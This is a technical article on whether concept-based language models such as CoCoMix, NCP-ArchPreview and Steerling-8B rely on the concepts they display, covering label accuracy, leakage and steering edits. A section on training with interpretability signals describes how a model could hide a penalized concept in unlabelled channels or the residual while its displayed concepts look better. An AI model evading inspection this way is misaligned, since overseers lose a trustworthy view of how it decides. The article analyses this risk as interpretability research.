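At this position, NCP-ArchPreview outputs one set of 4,096 weights that describes all four tokens of "cancelled until Monday morning" together. The entry with the largest weight isn't always the one nearest the predicted vector. Suppose three entries are (4, 0), (−4, 0) and (0, 1), with weights of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25. The predicted vector is their weighted sum, (0.2, 0.25), because the first two entries almost cancel out. The nearest entry is (0, 1), which has the smallest weight.

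Each number from Steerling-8B is a named concept's contribution to the logit of "cancelled". The model can also list the prompt words that mattered most and the training passages most similar to its output. Guide Labs describes those passages as similar to the output and doesn't claim that they caused it.

### Borrowed descriptions in CoCoMix

To interpret "feature 8112", a reader needs a description of that feature in GPT-2's SAE. The description has to fit the feature in GPT-2, and the new model has to predict the feature in the right places. Errors at these two steps can add up. Suppose a description fits 80% of the places where a feature matters in GPT-2, and 60% of the new model's predictions of that feature are correct. If the errors are independent, the description would be right for about 48% of the new model's predictions.

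Tack and colleagues name six of the 32,768 features: website addresses, years and months, dollar amounts, phones, politics and law, and an aggressive tone. They checked the names by raising each feature in CoCoMix and in GPT-2's SAE and comparing the texts the two models wrote. They conclude that CoCoMix has learned concepts aligned with GPT-2's. But a model could write web addresses when that feature is raised and still predict the feature at the wrong moments. The six also aren't a random sample, since Tack and colleagues chose them during their analysis.

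The preprint does not report how accurately the new model predicts its labels. To measure this, one could run GPT-2 and its SAE on new text and count how many of the four labels at each position appear among the new model's top 32 features. One could also collect passages where the new model's logit for a feature is high and ask people whether GPT-2's description fits them. Neither check requires further training.

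The preprint does examine how the new model uses its predictions. Each feature has a column $W_{:,i}$ in the compression matrix, and Tack and colleagues measured the length of every column in the 386-million-parameter model:

$$\lVert W_{:,i}\rVert_2=\sqrt{\sum_{j=1}^{d}W_{j,i}^2}$$

About 1,900 features (5.8%) had vectors shorter than 0.01. Even with a logit of 7, such a feature adds a vector no longer than 0.07, so it could be at the top of the printed list and have almost no effect on the text.

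Tack and colleagues infer that the model learns to ignore features that don't help it. These features could instead just be rare. The column of a feature that never reaches the top 32 is updated only by weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each training step. But at the preprint's settings, weight decay would only shrink such a column to about half its original length over 20 billion tokens, which seems to be the number used in this run. That makes their explanation more likely. A column longer than 0.01 still doesn't show that a feature is important, and the analysis doesn't test whether the feature's description is accurate.

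### How well autoencoder features work as labels

CoCoMix's labels can't be more meaningful than the SAE features behind them, and Guide Labs doubts that these features are very trustworthy. It cites the disagreement between SAEs trained with different random seeds, as well as a result from Korznikov and colleagues (2026), who found that random baseline SAEs matched fully trained ones on sparse probing and causal editing. Sparse probing tests whether a simple classifier can detect a property of the text, such as its language, from only a few features. Causal editing tests how changing a feature affects a model's output.

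The result means that a good score on these two tests is poor evidence that trained features are meaningful, though it doesn't prove that they are meaningless. A large dictionary gives a classifier many directions to choose from, and a few may track a property by chance. Guide Labs also stands to benefit from this result, because it develops an alternative to SAEs.

Disagreement between SAEs trained with different random seeds is a weaker argument against CoCoMix's labels than against SAE labels in general. Two SAEs might divide the same subject differently, for example into "ferries" and "trains" in one and "cancellations" and "timetables" in the other, and all four labels could be accurate. CoCoMix also uses one fixed SAE, so feature 8112 refers to the same GPT-2 feature in every model trained with it. The disagreement matters more when a feature is missing from the printout. If no feature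 for ferries appears, the SAE may have divided the subject another way, and the model might still represent ferries.

Defenders of SAEs can also point to some convincing features. Guide Labs itself calls the discovery of features for the Golden Gate Bridge, emotional states and safety-relevant behaviour "striking". But a few good examples don't show how accurate a typical description is among tens of thousands of features.

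A label can seem more accurate than it is if it is tested only where its feature is active, as Gao and colleagues found with their "don't stop" feature. Suppose a feature is active at 20 positions in a text, all of them on the word "stop", and "stop" occurs 100 times. The label "stop" fits all 20 positions, so this test gives it 100%. But if someone used the label to predict where the feature is active, only 20% of their predictions would be right.

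Probes, small classifiers that each test for one chosen property, are an alternative to SAE features. A developer who wants to know whether a passage is about shipping can label some examples and measure the probe's accuracy directly. But probes find only what someone thought to look for, and each new concept needs its own probe. Guide Labs also cites studies in which probes reached high accuracy on randomized representations, and in which probes for grammar failed on text from a different domain.

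### What codebook entries mean

Neither codebook project reports a study of what its entries mean. Liu and colleagues suggest that ConceptLM generalizes well because its codebook stores "fundamental conceptual representations", but their evidence is lower perplexity on other texts, which supports better prediction, not entries that people can interpret. The models use nearly all their entries, but that doesn't show the entries are interpretable either, since an entry can match thousands of passages that have nothing recognizable in common.

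Single entries in NCP-ArchPreview's codebooks are unlikely to have narrow meanings, because each codebook has only 128 entries. If the model uses them equally often, each appears in one of every 128 four-token groups, or once every 512 tokens on average. That is about once per page, too often for an entry to mean something as specific as ferry cancellations. A narrow meaning would need a combination of entries. If entries from different codebooks were independent, a given pair would occur in one of every 16,384 groups, but there are about 8 million such pairs to describe.

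Single entries might still have broad meanings, such as "a number follows" or "formal writing". To find out, a researcher could list the words that are unusually common in the groups matched to each entry, and ask people what those words have in common. With 4,096 entries, this would be much less work than describing the features of GPT-2's SAE. People might find no shared meaning, since the codebook loss rewards entries only for being close to the hidden states.

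The codebooks hold information useful for particular subjects. The *NCP-ArchPreview Technical Report* compares retraining only the codebooks and their prediction heads on new material against using LoRA, a common method that adds small trainable matrices to a model. Both methods trained 17 million parameters. The mathematics and code scores are averages over several tests, and the knowledge score is from the quiz questions in TriviaQA.

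| Subject | Before retraining | Codebooks and heads | LoRA |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Mathematics | 30.56 | 34.83 | 33.71 |
| Code | 30.04 | 32.69 | 31.38 |
| Knowledge | 40.28 | 49.47 | 57.76 |

The report calls the codebooks a "compact interface" between tokens and concepts. That seems fair for retraining, but it doesn't mean people can read the codebooks. Even if people named the entries, retraining could make the names outdated, because it moves the entries and changes when the model predicts them.

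### How accurate the Atlas labels are

Whether the names in Steerling-8B's printout are right depends partly on how accurately Atlas labelled the training text. Guide Labs had a language model rate the labels at each stage from 1 to 5. A rating of 2 means the label is at least minimally present in the chunk of text, and the company counts this as a success.

| Labels | Pairs of label and chunk | Average rating | Ratings of 2 or more | Chunks averaging 2 or more |
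|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Original tags | 21.3 million | 3.62 | 97.5% | 99.9% |
| Concepts derived from the tags | 12.2 million | 3.50 | 98.0% | 99.7% |
| Concepts predicted by the annotator | 4.9 million | 2.94 | | 95.5% |

Human raters also scored the tags and derived concepts on samples of 50 chunks. Their scores were about 0.4 points higher than the language model's, so the model's scores don't seem inflated.

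The bottom row matters most for Steerling-8B because it covers the annotator that labelled the model's training text. That annotator's labels have the lowest average rating, and only the language model rated them. The 95.5% is also easier to reach than it seems, because a chunk with ratings of 1, 1 and 5 averages 2.3 and counts as a success even though two of its three labels are wrong.

Guide Labs suggests that the lower ratings come from the annotator's training data, which has no examples confirmed to lack a concept, and from limits on the number of predictions per category. The larger number of labels may also lower the ratings. Dividing pairs by chunks gives about eight predicted concepts per chunk, compared with about four derived from the original tags, and the extra ones may be less relevant. The test was also harder than one on ordinary text, because the chunks came from a collection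 with extra examples of rare concepts.

These ratings don't account for missing labels. If the annotator labels the ferry passage "severe weather disruption" and overlooks "passenger shipping", the passage still gets a high rating. Guide Labs notes that standard measures of precision don't work well here either, because a correct prediction counts as an error if the original labels omitted it. The high ratings are good evidence that most of the labels Atlas assigned are correct, but not that it found most of the concepts in the text.

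The list of concepts is also much more detailed for some subjects than for others. When Guide Labs sorted the concepts using the Library of Congress's book classification, 38% were in science, 15% each in technology and the social sciences, and 8% in medicine. The other 16 classes, which include law, history and the arts, make up the remaining quarter. Algebra, geometry and analysis alone have more than 3,700 concepts. The predicted concepts may therefore describe mathematical text much more precisely than historical text.

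### Testing the names on people

A language model wrote the names of the Atlas concepts, and language models can write a fluent name for a group of texts that have little in common. Guide Labs tested for this with a human study based on "lifted words", which are words that occur unusually often in the chunks labelled with a concept. The lift of a word $w$ for a concept $c$ is

$$\text{lift}(w,c)=\frac{P(w\mid c)}{P(w)}$$

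If "ferry" makes up one in 100,000 words overall but one in 500 words in chunks about passenger shipping, its lift is 200. The procedure leaves out very rare words because they can have a high lift by chance.

In the first phase, people saw only the lifted words for a concept. They named the concept and rated how clearly the words pointed to a single idea. They could also say that the words didn't form a recognizable concept, so they didn't have to invent a meaning for unrelated words.

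In the second phase, people rated from 1 to 5 how well various names fit the same words, without being told where each name came from. Nobody rated a name they had written. The average ratings were:

| Name | Average rating |
|---|---:|
| Atlas's name for the concept | 3.98 |
| Names written by people in the first phase | 3.50 |
| Name of a concept with a similar label | 2.72 |
| Name of a neighbouring concept in the classification | 2.08 |
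| Deliberately generic name | 1.62 |

Raters scored the Atlas names 0.48 points higher than the human ones, even though people wrote theirs from the same words the raters used, while Atlas worked from tags. Smoother wording could account for some of that lead. But it doesn't explain the much larger lead over the names of similar and neighbouring concepts, which Atlas also wrote and which should be equally fluent, so raters were evidently responding to meaning. The names of similar concepts still scored 2.72, which shows that a wrong name can seem fairly plausible when it is close to the right one.

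The study provides good evidence that people can understand the list of concepts, and the other designs lack comparable evidence. But it tests the concept names against Atlas's labels for the training text, so it doesn't show whether Steerling-8B activates "passenger shipping", for example, when given text about a ferry.

### Measuring whether the model matches its labels

Guide Labs uses four metrics to evaluate the model itself. Concept accuracy measures how well the model predicts the labelled concepts. Alignment measures how closely each concept's vector matches its human-readable label. The other two measure how cleanly the model separates the known channel from the unknown one, and how much of its prediction passes through concepts instead of the residual.

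A concept can have high accuracy but poor alignment, or the reverse, because accuracy depends on when the concept is active, while alignment depends on its vector, which determines how the concept affects the output. A well-aligned vector for "passenger shipping" should favour words such as "ferry" and "port". If the concept were active in all the right passages but its vector mainly favoured "insurance", its accuracy would be high, but its label would still mislead anyone trying to explain the output.

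Guide Labs reports that all four metrics improve with more training compute, in both autoregressive and diffusion models. Trends from small models closely predicted three of the four metrics for Steerling-8B. The company concludes that models of this kind become easier to understand as they get larger. This would be important if it held for much larger models.

Some of the improvement in larger models is expected. The smallest model's backbone has only 9 million parameters, and recognizing tens of thousands of topics is difficult for a model that small. Training also directly rewards concept accuracy and the separation of the two channels, so larger models should get better at both, just as they get better at predicting tokens. Alignment is more informative because no loss term compares a concept's vector with the wording of its label, although it depends on the training recipe, as the small-scale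 test of teacher forcing showed.

Higher concept accuracy also doesn't necessarily mean fewer mistakes. At this scale the labels come from the annotator, so a model that reproduced them perfectly would also reproduce the annotator's errors. High accuracy doesn't rule out leakage either. Suppose the activation for "sports" is 0.7 in passages about men's teams, 0.9 in passages about women's teams, and close to zero everywhere else. The model identifies every sports passage correctly, but the activation also carries information about gender, which isn't part of the label.

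### Naming the unlabelled concepts

Steerling-8B has three unlabelled concepts for each labelled one. As with SAE features, someone has to name the unlabelled concepts after training before people can read their part of the printout. The lifted-word method could also help with this. A researcher would collect the passages where an unlabelled concept is most active, list the words that are unusually common in them, and ask people to name the concept.

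This will probably work less well than it did for the Atlas concepts. Atlas discarded incoherent groups before training, but training doesn't require an unlabelled concept to be coherent. The unknown channel also has to represent whatever distinguishes one word from the next, so some of its concepts may reflect grammar or word choice, which a list of words from the surrounding passages wouldn't reveal.

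The effects of these concepts on the output also overlap. The model builds each of their vectors from the same 256 directions $D_r$, with weights $a_{jr}$ for concept $j$, so the amount the concept adds to a token's logit per unit of activation is

$$U_j^\top W_y=\sum_{r=1}^{256}a_{jr}\,D_r^\top W_y$$

Every unlabelled concept therefore changes token logits through a mixture of the same 256 patterns. Two unlabelled concepts may be active in quite different passages and still raise the logits of many of the same tokens. A name based on where a concept is active could therefore be a poor description of how it affects the model's predictions.

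Guide Labs argues that a fixed list of concepts makes explanations comparable between training runs, because a concept such as "passenger shipping" has the same description in each. The argument doesn't apply to the unlabelled concepts, since a second run could learn a different set, which people would then have to name.

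## Whether the model relies on the concepts it displays

A concept can have an accurate name and still have little to do with what the model writes. Suppose a printout explains the word "ferry" by the concept "passenger shipping". That explanation combines three claims:

- **Detection:** a network can predict the concept from the hidden state.
- **Contribution:** the concept affects the output, so changing it would change the probabilities.
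- **Description:** the label says what the concept contributes.

Each claim needs its own evidence, and a high score for concept accuracy supports only detection.

The earlier "sports" concept has an activation of 0.7 for men's teams, 0.9 for women's teams and almost zero elsewhere. Suppose the model is choosing between "his" and "her", the concept adds 10 to the logit of "her" for each unit of activation, and the rest of the hidden state adds 8 to the logit of "his". In a passage about a men's team, the logits are 7 for "her" and 8 for "his", so "her" has a probability of 27%. In a passage about a women's team, the logits are 9 and 8, so "her" has a probability of 73%.

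The activation detects every sports passage. The concept also contributes to the prediction of "her", which would have almost no chance without it. The printout would correctly show "sports: +9.0", but the label "sports" doesn't explain the choice of pronoun, which depends on the difference between 0.7 and 0.9.

### Paths around the concept

Several works study models that predict from concepts plus some other information. One of them, *Quantifying the Accuracy-Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models* (2025), explains that these models include a path for the other information because a strict bottleneck limits accuracy to what the listed concepts can support. CoCoMix, next-concept prediction and Steerling-8B all have such a path.

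In CoCoMix, the upper layers receive each full hidden state $h_t$ and the concept vector $\hat{c}_t$. The model computes $\hat{c}_t$ from $h_t$ alone, so the vector contains nothing that the upper layers couldn't compute from $h_t$. In the ferry passage, these layers could predict "cancelled" from the information about the storm and the ferry in the hidden states, whatever the concept vector contains.

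With next-concept prediction, too, information can reach the output without passing through the predicted concepts. The concept module computes its vector from the encoder's states for earlier tokens, and the model adds this vector to the token states instead of replacing them with it. NCP-ArchPreview also has connections that carry encoder states directly to the decoder.

A vector without new information can still help, because later layers don't have to compute the same thing themselves. Tack and colleagues' ablations suggest that the inserted vector does help in CoCoMix, since most of the gain depended on it. But those ablations compare the average loss of separately trained models, so they don't show whether the concepts mattered for a particular word.

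A more direct test, using a single trained model, would be to replace the concept vector at one position with the average concept vector, leave the token states unchanged, and measure how much the probability of the next token changes. A large change would show that the model was using some information in the vector, though not necessarily the concept named in the feature's description.

### How much passes through Steerling-8B's channels

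Steerling-8B has no path outside its accounts, because the known, unknown and residual channels add up to the whole hidden state. Guide Labs measures how much of a prediction comes from concepts with a ratio it calls concept contribution:

$$\frac{|\hat{k}^\top W_y|+|\hat{u}^\top W_y|}{|\hat{k}^\top W_y|+|\hat{u}^\top W_y|+|\varepsilon^\top W_y|}$$

In the earlier "interest rates" example, the labelled concepts add 3.65 to the logit of "rates", the unlabelled one adds 0.60 and the residual adds 0.25. Together, the concepts contribute 4.25 of the total 4.50, a ratio of 0.94. The ratio for the labelled concepts alone is 0.81.

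For Steerling-8B, the ratio rose from 0.62 to 0.85 during pretraining and reached 0.876 after mid-training, which leaves about 12% for the residual. The ratio combines labelled and unlabelled concepts, so it doesn't show how much of a prediction comes from labelled ones. The unlabelled concepts probably contribute a good deal, since giving each one its own vector in a 1.5-billion-parameter model, instead of building them all from 256 shared directions, raised the ratio from about 0.80 to 0.90.

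The ratio also rises with training compute in both autoregressive and diffusion models. A curve fitted to the small diffusion models predicted a ratio of 0.919 for Steerling-8B, but the residual's actual share is about one and a half times the predicted 8%. The curve levels off at 1.0, though the 90% interval for that ceiling extends down to 0.856, below Steerling-8B's ratio. It is therefore unclear from the small models whether the residual would disappear in a much larger model or keep roughly its present share.

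Even an accurate share of the logit can be misleading, because the choice between two tokens depends only on the difference between their logits. Suppose the concepts add 7 to the logits of both "rates" and "groups", while the residual adds 1 to "rates" and subtracts 1 from "groups". Concept contribution is 0.875 for both tokens, almost exactly Steerling-8B's average. Yet the residual alone makes "rates" more likely than "groups", with a probability of 88%.

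Contributions of opposite sign can also inflate the ratio. If the labelled concepts add 5 to a logit, the unlabelled ones subtract 4 and the residual adds 1, the ratio is 0.9, although the residual supplies half of the final logit of 2. Guide Labs cautions that a high ratio does not prove the decomposition is good. A model without a residual automatically scores 1.0, even though it performs worse.

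Labelled and unlabelled concepts also became harder to tell apart during pretraining. The independence loss, which measures linear overlap between the two channels, stayed low for about two-thirds of the run and then rose sharply. Guide Labs attributes the rise to heavier masking and to the model's growing reliance on its own concept predictions. Concept contribution was rising over the same period, so more of the prediction was passing through concepts as the overlap grew.

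Mid-training reduced the overlap between the labelled and unlabelled concept channels by 19%. Any remaining overlap affects the concepts the model displays. If both channels represent monetary policy, training could shift some of that topic's contribution from the labelled concept to an unlabelled one without changing the generated text.

Ismail and colleagues trained probes to detect the labelled concepts, and the probes did better on the concept representations than on the residual ones at every size tested. This is some evidence that the labelled channel holds distinctive information, but it doesn't show which representations the output depends on.

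### How activations carry more than their labels

The failure in the sports example is leakage, which researchers have studied mainly in concept bottlenecks for classification. Most of these models use soft concepts, whose activations can take any value between 0 and 1. Hard concepts are either 0 or 1. *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) defines leakage as the information about the output $y$ that the soft activations $\hat{c}$ add to the hard values $c$:

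$$I_{\text{leakage}}=H(y\mid c)-H(y\mid \hat{c},c)$$

Here $H$ is the remaining uncertainty, in bits. Suppose half of all sports passages are about women's teams and the pronoun always matches the team. Knowing only that a passage is about sports leaves one bit of uncertainty about the pronoun. Knowing whether the activation is 0.7 or 0.9 removes that uncertainty, so the leakage is one bit.

In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) trained one network to give the probabilities that a handwritten digit is a 4 and that it is a 5, using images that contained neither. A second network then had to tell odd digits from even ones using only those two probabilities. The correct answer to both concept questions was always no, so accuracy should have been 50%, but it was 69%.

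A probability depends on how far an image lies from the network's boundary for "4" or "5", so small differences between low probabilities reflect something about the digit's shape. The first network finished training before the second one started, so nothing had rewarded it for passing on information about odd and even digits.

Training the two parts together can produce much more leakage. In another experiment by Mahinpei and colleagues, the answer was positive when at least two of three independent yes-or-no concepts were true, but the model had labels for only two of the concepts. The researchers measured performance by AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one.

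With only the true values of two concepts, the best possible AUC is 0.875. The two concepts determine the answer when they agree but give no information about it when they disagree. They disagree in half of the positive cases and half of the negative ones, so a quarter of all positive-negative pairs are ties, and guessing gets half of those wrong. But the jointly trained model reached 0.999 because its two activations also carried information about the missing concept.

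### Remedies, and whether anyone has tested a language model

One proposed cause of leakage is a bottleneck that is too small for the task, so that the labelled concepts also have to encode information that doesn't fit elsewhere. *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (2025) traces this idea to Sawada and Nakamura, who added unlabelled concepts to hold the extra information. Steerling-8B's unknown channel could help in the same way.

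The evidence for this remedy is mixed. When Mahinpei and colleagues added an unlabelled activation to their model, it didn't reliably pick up the missing concept, and it sometimes carried information about the labelled ones. They also tested a method that removes correlations between concepts, but they could still predict each concept from the representations of the others, because uncorrelated quantities can still depend on each other. Steerling-8B's independence loss has the same limitation. The experiments show that Steerling-8B's safeguards can't rule out leakage, but they were small and used toy data and digits, so they don't show that the model leaks.

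Researchers disagree about whether hard concepts prevent leakage. According to *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025), a hard bottleneck by definition can't leak, because the concept predictor trains separately and its outputs become 0 or 1 before the final step. Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of meaningless hard concepts can together reveal a lot about the data. Both can be right, since rounding removes the information in the size of each activation but not in the pattern of ones and zeros.

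Rounding the concept activations in Steerling-8B would remove the difference between 0.7 and 0.9, but the choice of which 32 of the 33,732 labelled concepts are active could still encode up to 364 bits. Specifying any token in the model's vocabulary takes only 17 bits.

Newer methods try to control leakage during training. *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) trains a model to classify images and texts, and penalizes activations that carry information about the answer beyond what the concepts mean. This model had the lowest leakage of those compared and was the only one that reliably improved when people corrected its concepts.

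Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and Laguna (2026) warn in *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* that an unrestricted residual in a concept bottleneck model is prone to leakage and may weaken edits, because it usually stays the same when someone changes a concept. Their model learns how concepts and residual variables vary together, so editing a concept also shifts the parts of the residual that depend on it.

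Low leakage does not by itself show that a model relies on its concepts. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) compares four kinds of bottleneck by how much more a predicted concept reveals about the answer than the concept's true value does. A standard bottleneck scored 0.052, while one called ECBM scored 0.002 because it predicts the answer from the image and not from its concepts. Concepts that a model ignores cannot leak, so a leakage test needs to be paired with a test of whether the concepts contribute to the answer.

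There appears to be no published leakage test of a language model that generates text. One common measure counts accuracy beyond what the true concepts allow as leakage. It wouldn't suit Steerling-8B, which has a side channel. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) makes an exception for such models because they can legitimately exceed that limit.

Because the model's weights are public, researchers could test individual concepts. They could collect passages labeled "sports" and check whether that concept's activation predicts the team's gender. To find out whether the output depends on this extra information, they could replace each active concept's activation with that concept's average and measure the change in loss. They would have to keep the residual at its original value, because it would otherwise cancel the change and leave the output the same.

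### The objection to training on interpretability signals

A post on LessWrong, a discussion forum popular with AI safety researchers, objects to the way Guide Labs trained Steerling-8B. Its author describes the model as essentially a diffusion model with a sparse autoencoder (SAE) before the output layer, plus a loss that pushes the activations to match labels. The author calls this "The Most Forbidden Technique", a nickname for training a model on the signals people use to inspect it. The worry is that the model could look interpretable even if the displayed concepts had no causal effect on its decisions. In other settings, optimizing an internal signal has made it less informative about what a model is doing.

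The technical report from Guide Labs sets five conditions for a faithful explanation, which provide a basis for judging whether the model relies on the concepts it displays. The last column of the table gives an assessment of the evidence for each condition.

| Condition | Requirement | Evidence for Steerling-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Nativeness | The concept is part of the computation that produces the logit | True by design, with a qualification about the residual |
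| Agreement | The stated contribution predicts the effect of an edit | Exact for edits at the last layer |
| Validity | Training prepared the model for such edits | Four short phases of mid-training |
| Interpretation | The label accurately describes the concept | Ratings of names and favoured tokens, but no leakage test |
| Coverage | Concepts account for a large enough share of the prediction | 0.876, including unlabelled concepts |

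Agreement has a precise definition. If an edit changes a logit by $\Delta\ell_y$ and the explanation predicts a change of $\widehat{\Delta\ell}_y$, the two must differ by no more than a chosen tolerance $\xi$:

$$|\Delta\ell_y-\widehat{\Delta\ell}_y|\le\xi$$

In the "interest rates" example, the concept "monetary policy" contributes 3.60 to the logit of "rates". Setting the concept's activation to zero while keeping everything else fixed lowers the logit by exactly 3.60. Editing a displayed concept at this layer therefore changes the output, which answers the strongest form of the LessWrong objection.

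But the exact sum is weaker evidence than it seems, because the residual makes the sum hold for any concepts at all. In the example, the known channel is (1.7, 1.1) and the residual is (0.1, 0.1). If someone replaced the known channel with the arbitrary vector (−3, 5) before the model computed the residual, the residual would become (4.8, −3.8). The three channels would still add up to the same hidden state, and "rates" would still get 62%, even though the breakdown would be meaningless.

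Training makes the real breakdown more informative, partly because residual dropout reduces the output layer's reliance on the residual. The case that the model relies on the concepts it displays therefore depends more on how well it performs without the residual than on whether the sum is exact.

The reply doesn't show whether the labels are right. Guide Labs classifies leakage as a failure of interpretation, and leakage can occur even when the stated contributions predict every edit correctly. Guide Labs' main evidence on the model's own concepts is an alignment score. A language model compared the labels of a sample of concepts with the tokens each concept's vector favours most, and rated the match 3.77 out of 5 on average. This score depends on the vectors, not the activations, so it can't show that "sports" is more active for women's teams.

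How strong the objection is also depends on what the training rewards. Training on an inspection signal is most dangerous when hiding something increases the model's reward, for example when the model loses reward each time a deception detector is active. Steerling-8B's concept loss rewards the model for recognizing topics in a text, and concealing them would not increase its reward.

That could change if models were rewarded for the concepts they use to reach a decision, which Guide Labs proposes as future work. A model trained this way could reduce the activation of a penalized concept while carrying the same information in unlabelled concepts or the residual. The displayed concepts would then look better without any change in how the model decides.

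### What happens before the last layer

Steerling-8B computes its concept activations only after all 32 transformer layers have finished, so any reasoning in that pass takes place without them. The concepts can affect later passes only through the tokens the model writes. CoCoMix inserts its concepts much earlier, so later layers can use them in reasoning but can also bypass them.

In one of the technical report's examples, a user asks whether to put all their savings into one stock, and the model warns about the risk and advises diversifying. The concepts that contribute most are "Risk and Danger", "Investing and Capital Markets", "Retail Speculative Trading", "Small Number Representations" and "Second-Person Address". These describe the answer's subject and style reasonably well, but they don't explain why the model advised against the plan, since an answer in favour of it could have much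 the same list.

A user can also trace the activations back to the prompt. Ismail and colleagues move each prompt word's vector in small steps from the vector that marks a hidden token to its actual value, and add up the estimated effect on a concept's activation. This might show that "savings" and "stock" activated "Investing and Capital Markets". But it identifies only which words mattered, not what the layers did with them. The explanation could be the same whether the model weighed the risks or repeated a familiar sentence about diversification.

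## Editing predicted concepts to change what a model writes

A predicted concept is a set of numbers inside the model, so a person can change it while the model runs and see whether the text changes. The CoCoMix and Steerling-8B teams have both done this, and the edits often work. It is less clear whether either model is easier to steer than an ordinary model of the same size, because neither team has made that comparison.

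### Scaling a logit in CoCoMix

To edit feature $i$, Tack and colleagues multiply its logit by a constant $s$ between −10 and 10. The model then compresses the logits as usual:

$$z'_{t,i}=s\,z_{t,i}, \qquad \hat{c}'_t=W\,\text{TopK}(z'_t)+b$$

If TopK keeps the feature both before and after the edit, the compressed vector changes by $(s-1)\,z_{t,i}\,W_{:,i}$. In the earlier "interest rates" example, "finance" has a logit of 1 and the column (1, 0), and the compressed vector is (1, 4). Scaling the logit by $s = 10$ changes the compressed vector to (10, 4), and scaling it by $s = 0$ gives (0, 4).

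Negative factors are less predictable. A factor of −10 gives "finance" a logit of −10, so TopK drops it and the vector is again (0, 4). As the formula stands, a negative factor removes an active concept but can't push the model towards its opposite. In the same example, "sport" has a logit of −1, so TopK already drops it and multiplying by 10 has no effect. Multiplying by −10 gives it the highest logit, so an attempt to suppress sport this way would activate it.

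The size of the edit also depends on the overall level of the logits, which the concept loss does not constrain. If every logit were 1 higher, the model would predict the same concept probabilities, but multiplying the "finance" logit by 10 would give 20 instead of 10. Adding a fixed amount to the logit, or setting it to a chosen value, would avoid both problems.

### From the compressed vector to the next word

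The edited vector enters the sequence next to the token's hidden state, which the edit does not change. The vector can affect the text through attention, because later positions can gather information from it. If the concept comes after the token in each pair, the vector can also affect the next token directly, because the model predicts that token at the concept's position.

Transformers of this type rescale each vector to a standard length before every operation, so a vector's effect on attention depends mostly on its direction rather than its length. Scaled to length 1, the unedited (1, 4) is about (0.24, 0.97), and the edited (10, 4) is about (0.93, 0.37). Multiplying the "finance" component by 100 instead of 10 would give about (1.00, 0.04), which is only slightly closer to pure "finance". Beyond a certain point, a stronger edit mainly reduces the influence of the other concepts.

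Strong edits may also make the text less fluent. Each layer adds an update to the vector at the concept's position, and if a strong edit has made that vector very long, the update has less effect on it. The context then has less influence on the prediction made there.

Once the model writes a word related to the edited concept, that word becomes part of its input. After "website, Ticketmaster.com", even an unedited model would probably keep writing about a website. An edit that directly changes only the first few words can therefore produce a long passage on the right topic.

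### The published CoCoMix examples

Tack and colleagues tested edits on the 386-million-parameter model with two prompts, "The best platform for buying tickets is the" and "Latent concept modeling is a". For comparison, they raised the same feature in GPT-2's SAE. That edit changes GPT-2's hidden state, whereas the CoCoMix edit changes a separate vector beside the model's hidden state. The table summarizes all eight pairs of results.

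| Prompt | Feature raised | CoCoMix | GPT-2 with its SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tickets | Website address | Names Ticketmaster.com | Names a web address for an online store |
| Tickets | Month or year | "by the end of the year", then broken phrases | A Facebook page, and tickets "for a month or two" |
| Tickets | Dollar amounts | A website, with a cost of 25 dollars | Several ticket prices in dollars |
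| Tickets | Phone | Buying tickets with an iPhone | Repeated mentions of the iPhone |
| Concept modeling | Month or year | Helping the community "by the end of the year" | Garbled phrases about a month and a two-year-old |
| Concept modeling | Phone | Data in a relational database | Android devices |
| Concept modeling | Politics and law | White House policy | A new law about data |
| Concept modeling | Aggressive tone | A puzzled question | A flat statement, then "A concept?" |

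Six of the eight CoCoMix outputs clearly express the intended concept, though one of them, the month-or-year edit on the ticket prompt, breaks down into repeated fragments about tickets and fans. Of the other two, the second phone edit produces text about databases, which have little to do with phones, and the "aggressive tone" output sounds confused rather than aggressive.

Some of these results also have little to do with the edit. GPT-2 completes the ticket prompt with "iphone app" even without an edit, so its phone example shows only that the edit made it mention phones more. CoCoMix begins three of its five ticket outputs, including the unedited one, with the stray word "vernacular", so its poor fluency isn't always a side effect of steering.

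The preprint doesn't give a success rate, and eight selected examples aren't enough to estimate one. It also doesn't state which factor produced each example. Every example raises a concept, so none shows whether the method can suppress one. It is also unclear how Tack and colleagues found their features. If they tried edits until the output showed a recognizable theme and then named the feature after it, the same output can't be used to test whether the name is right. The second prompt is a better check for "month or year" and "phone", which they had already identified on the first prompt, and one of those two edits worked.

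Measuring the success rate properly would require a random sample of features with descriptions fixed in advance, many prompts, and judges who don't know which feature the experimenter raised.

### Two places to edit Steerling-8B

In Steerling-8B, the simplest edit changes a concept's activation in the final module from $k_i$ to $k'_i$ while keeping the unknown and residual channels fixed. The logit of token $y$ then changes by

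$$\Delta\ell_y=(k'_i-k_i)\,K_i^\top W_y$$

This edit works well for removing a concept but can do little to strengthen one that is already active. In the example, "monetary policy" has an activation of 0.9, and activations normally can't exceed 1. Removing the concept lowers the logit of "rates" by 3.60, but raising its activation to 1 adds only 0.40.

For stronger steering, Guide Labs intervenes earlier. Its researchers scale the concept's vector to length 1, multiply it by a strength $\gamma$, and add it to the hidden state at every layer $l$ from a chosen layer $L_{\text{inj}}$ upwards:

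$$h_t^{(l)} \leftarrow h_t^{(l)}+\gamma\,e_c, \qquad e_c=\frac{K_c}{\lVert K_c\rVert_2}, \qquad l\ge L_{\text{inj}}$$

They apply the vector only at positions where the model hasn't yet chosen a token. As the model fills in a block, fewer positions receive the vector, so the edit fades by itself.

The same strength would affect some concepts much more than others, because their vectors line up differently with the output layer. Guide Labs therefore chooses $\gamma$ so that one addition just before the output layer would raise the most affected token's logit by a fixed amount $\tau$:

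$$\gamma=\frac{\tau}{\max_y e_c^\top W_y}$$

For "monetary policy", $K_c$ is (2, 1), so $e_c$ is (0.89, 0.45). Adding one unit of $e_c$ raises the logit of "rates" by 1.79 and the logit of "groups" by 1.34. When $\tau$ is 3, $\gamma$ is 1.68, so the two logits rise by 3.00 and 2.25, and the probability of "rates" goes from 62% to 78%. In the real procedure, the additions accumulate over many layers, which also transform them, so the final effect can be quite different from $\tau$.

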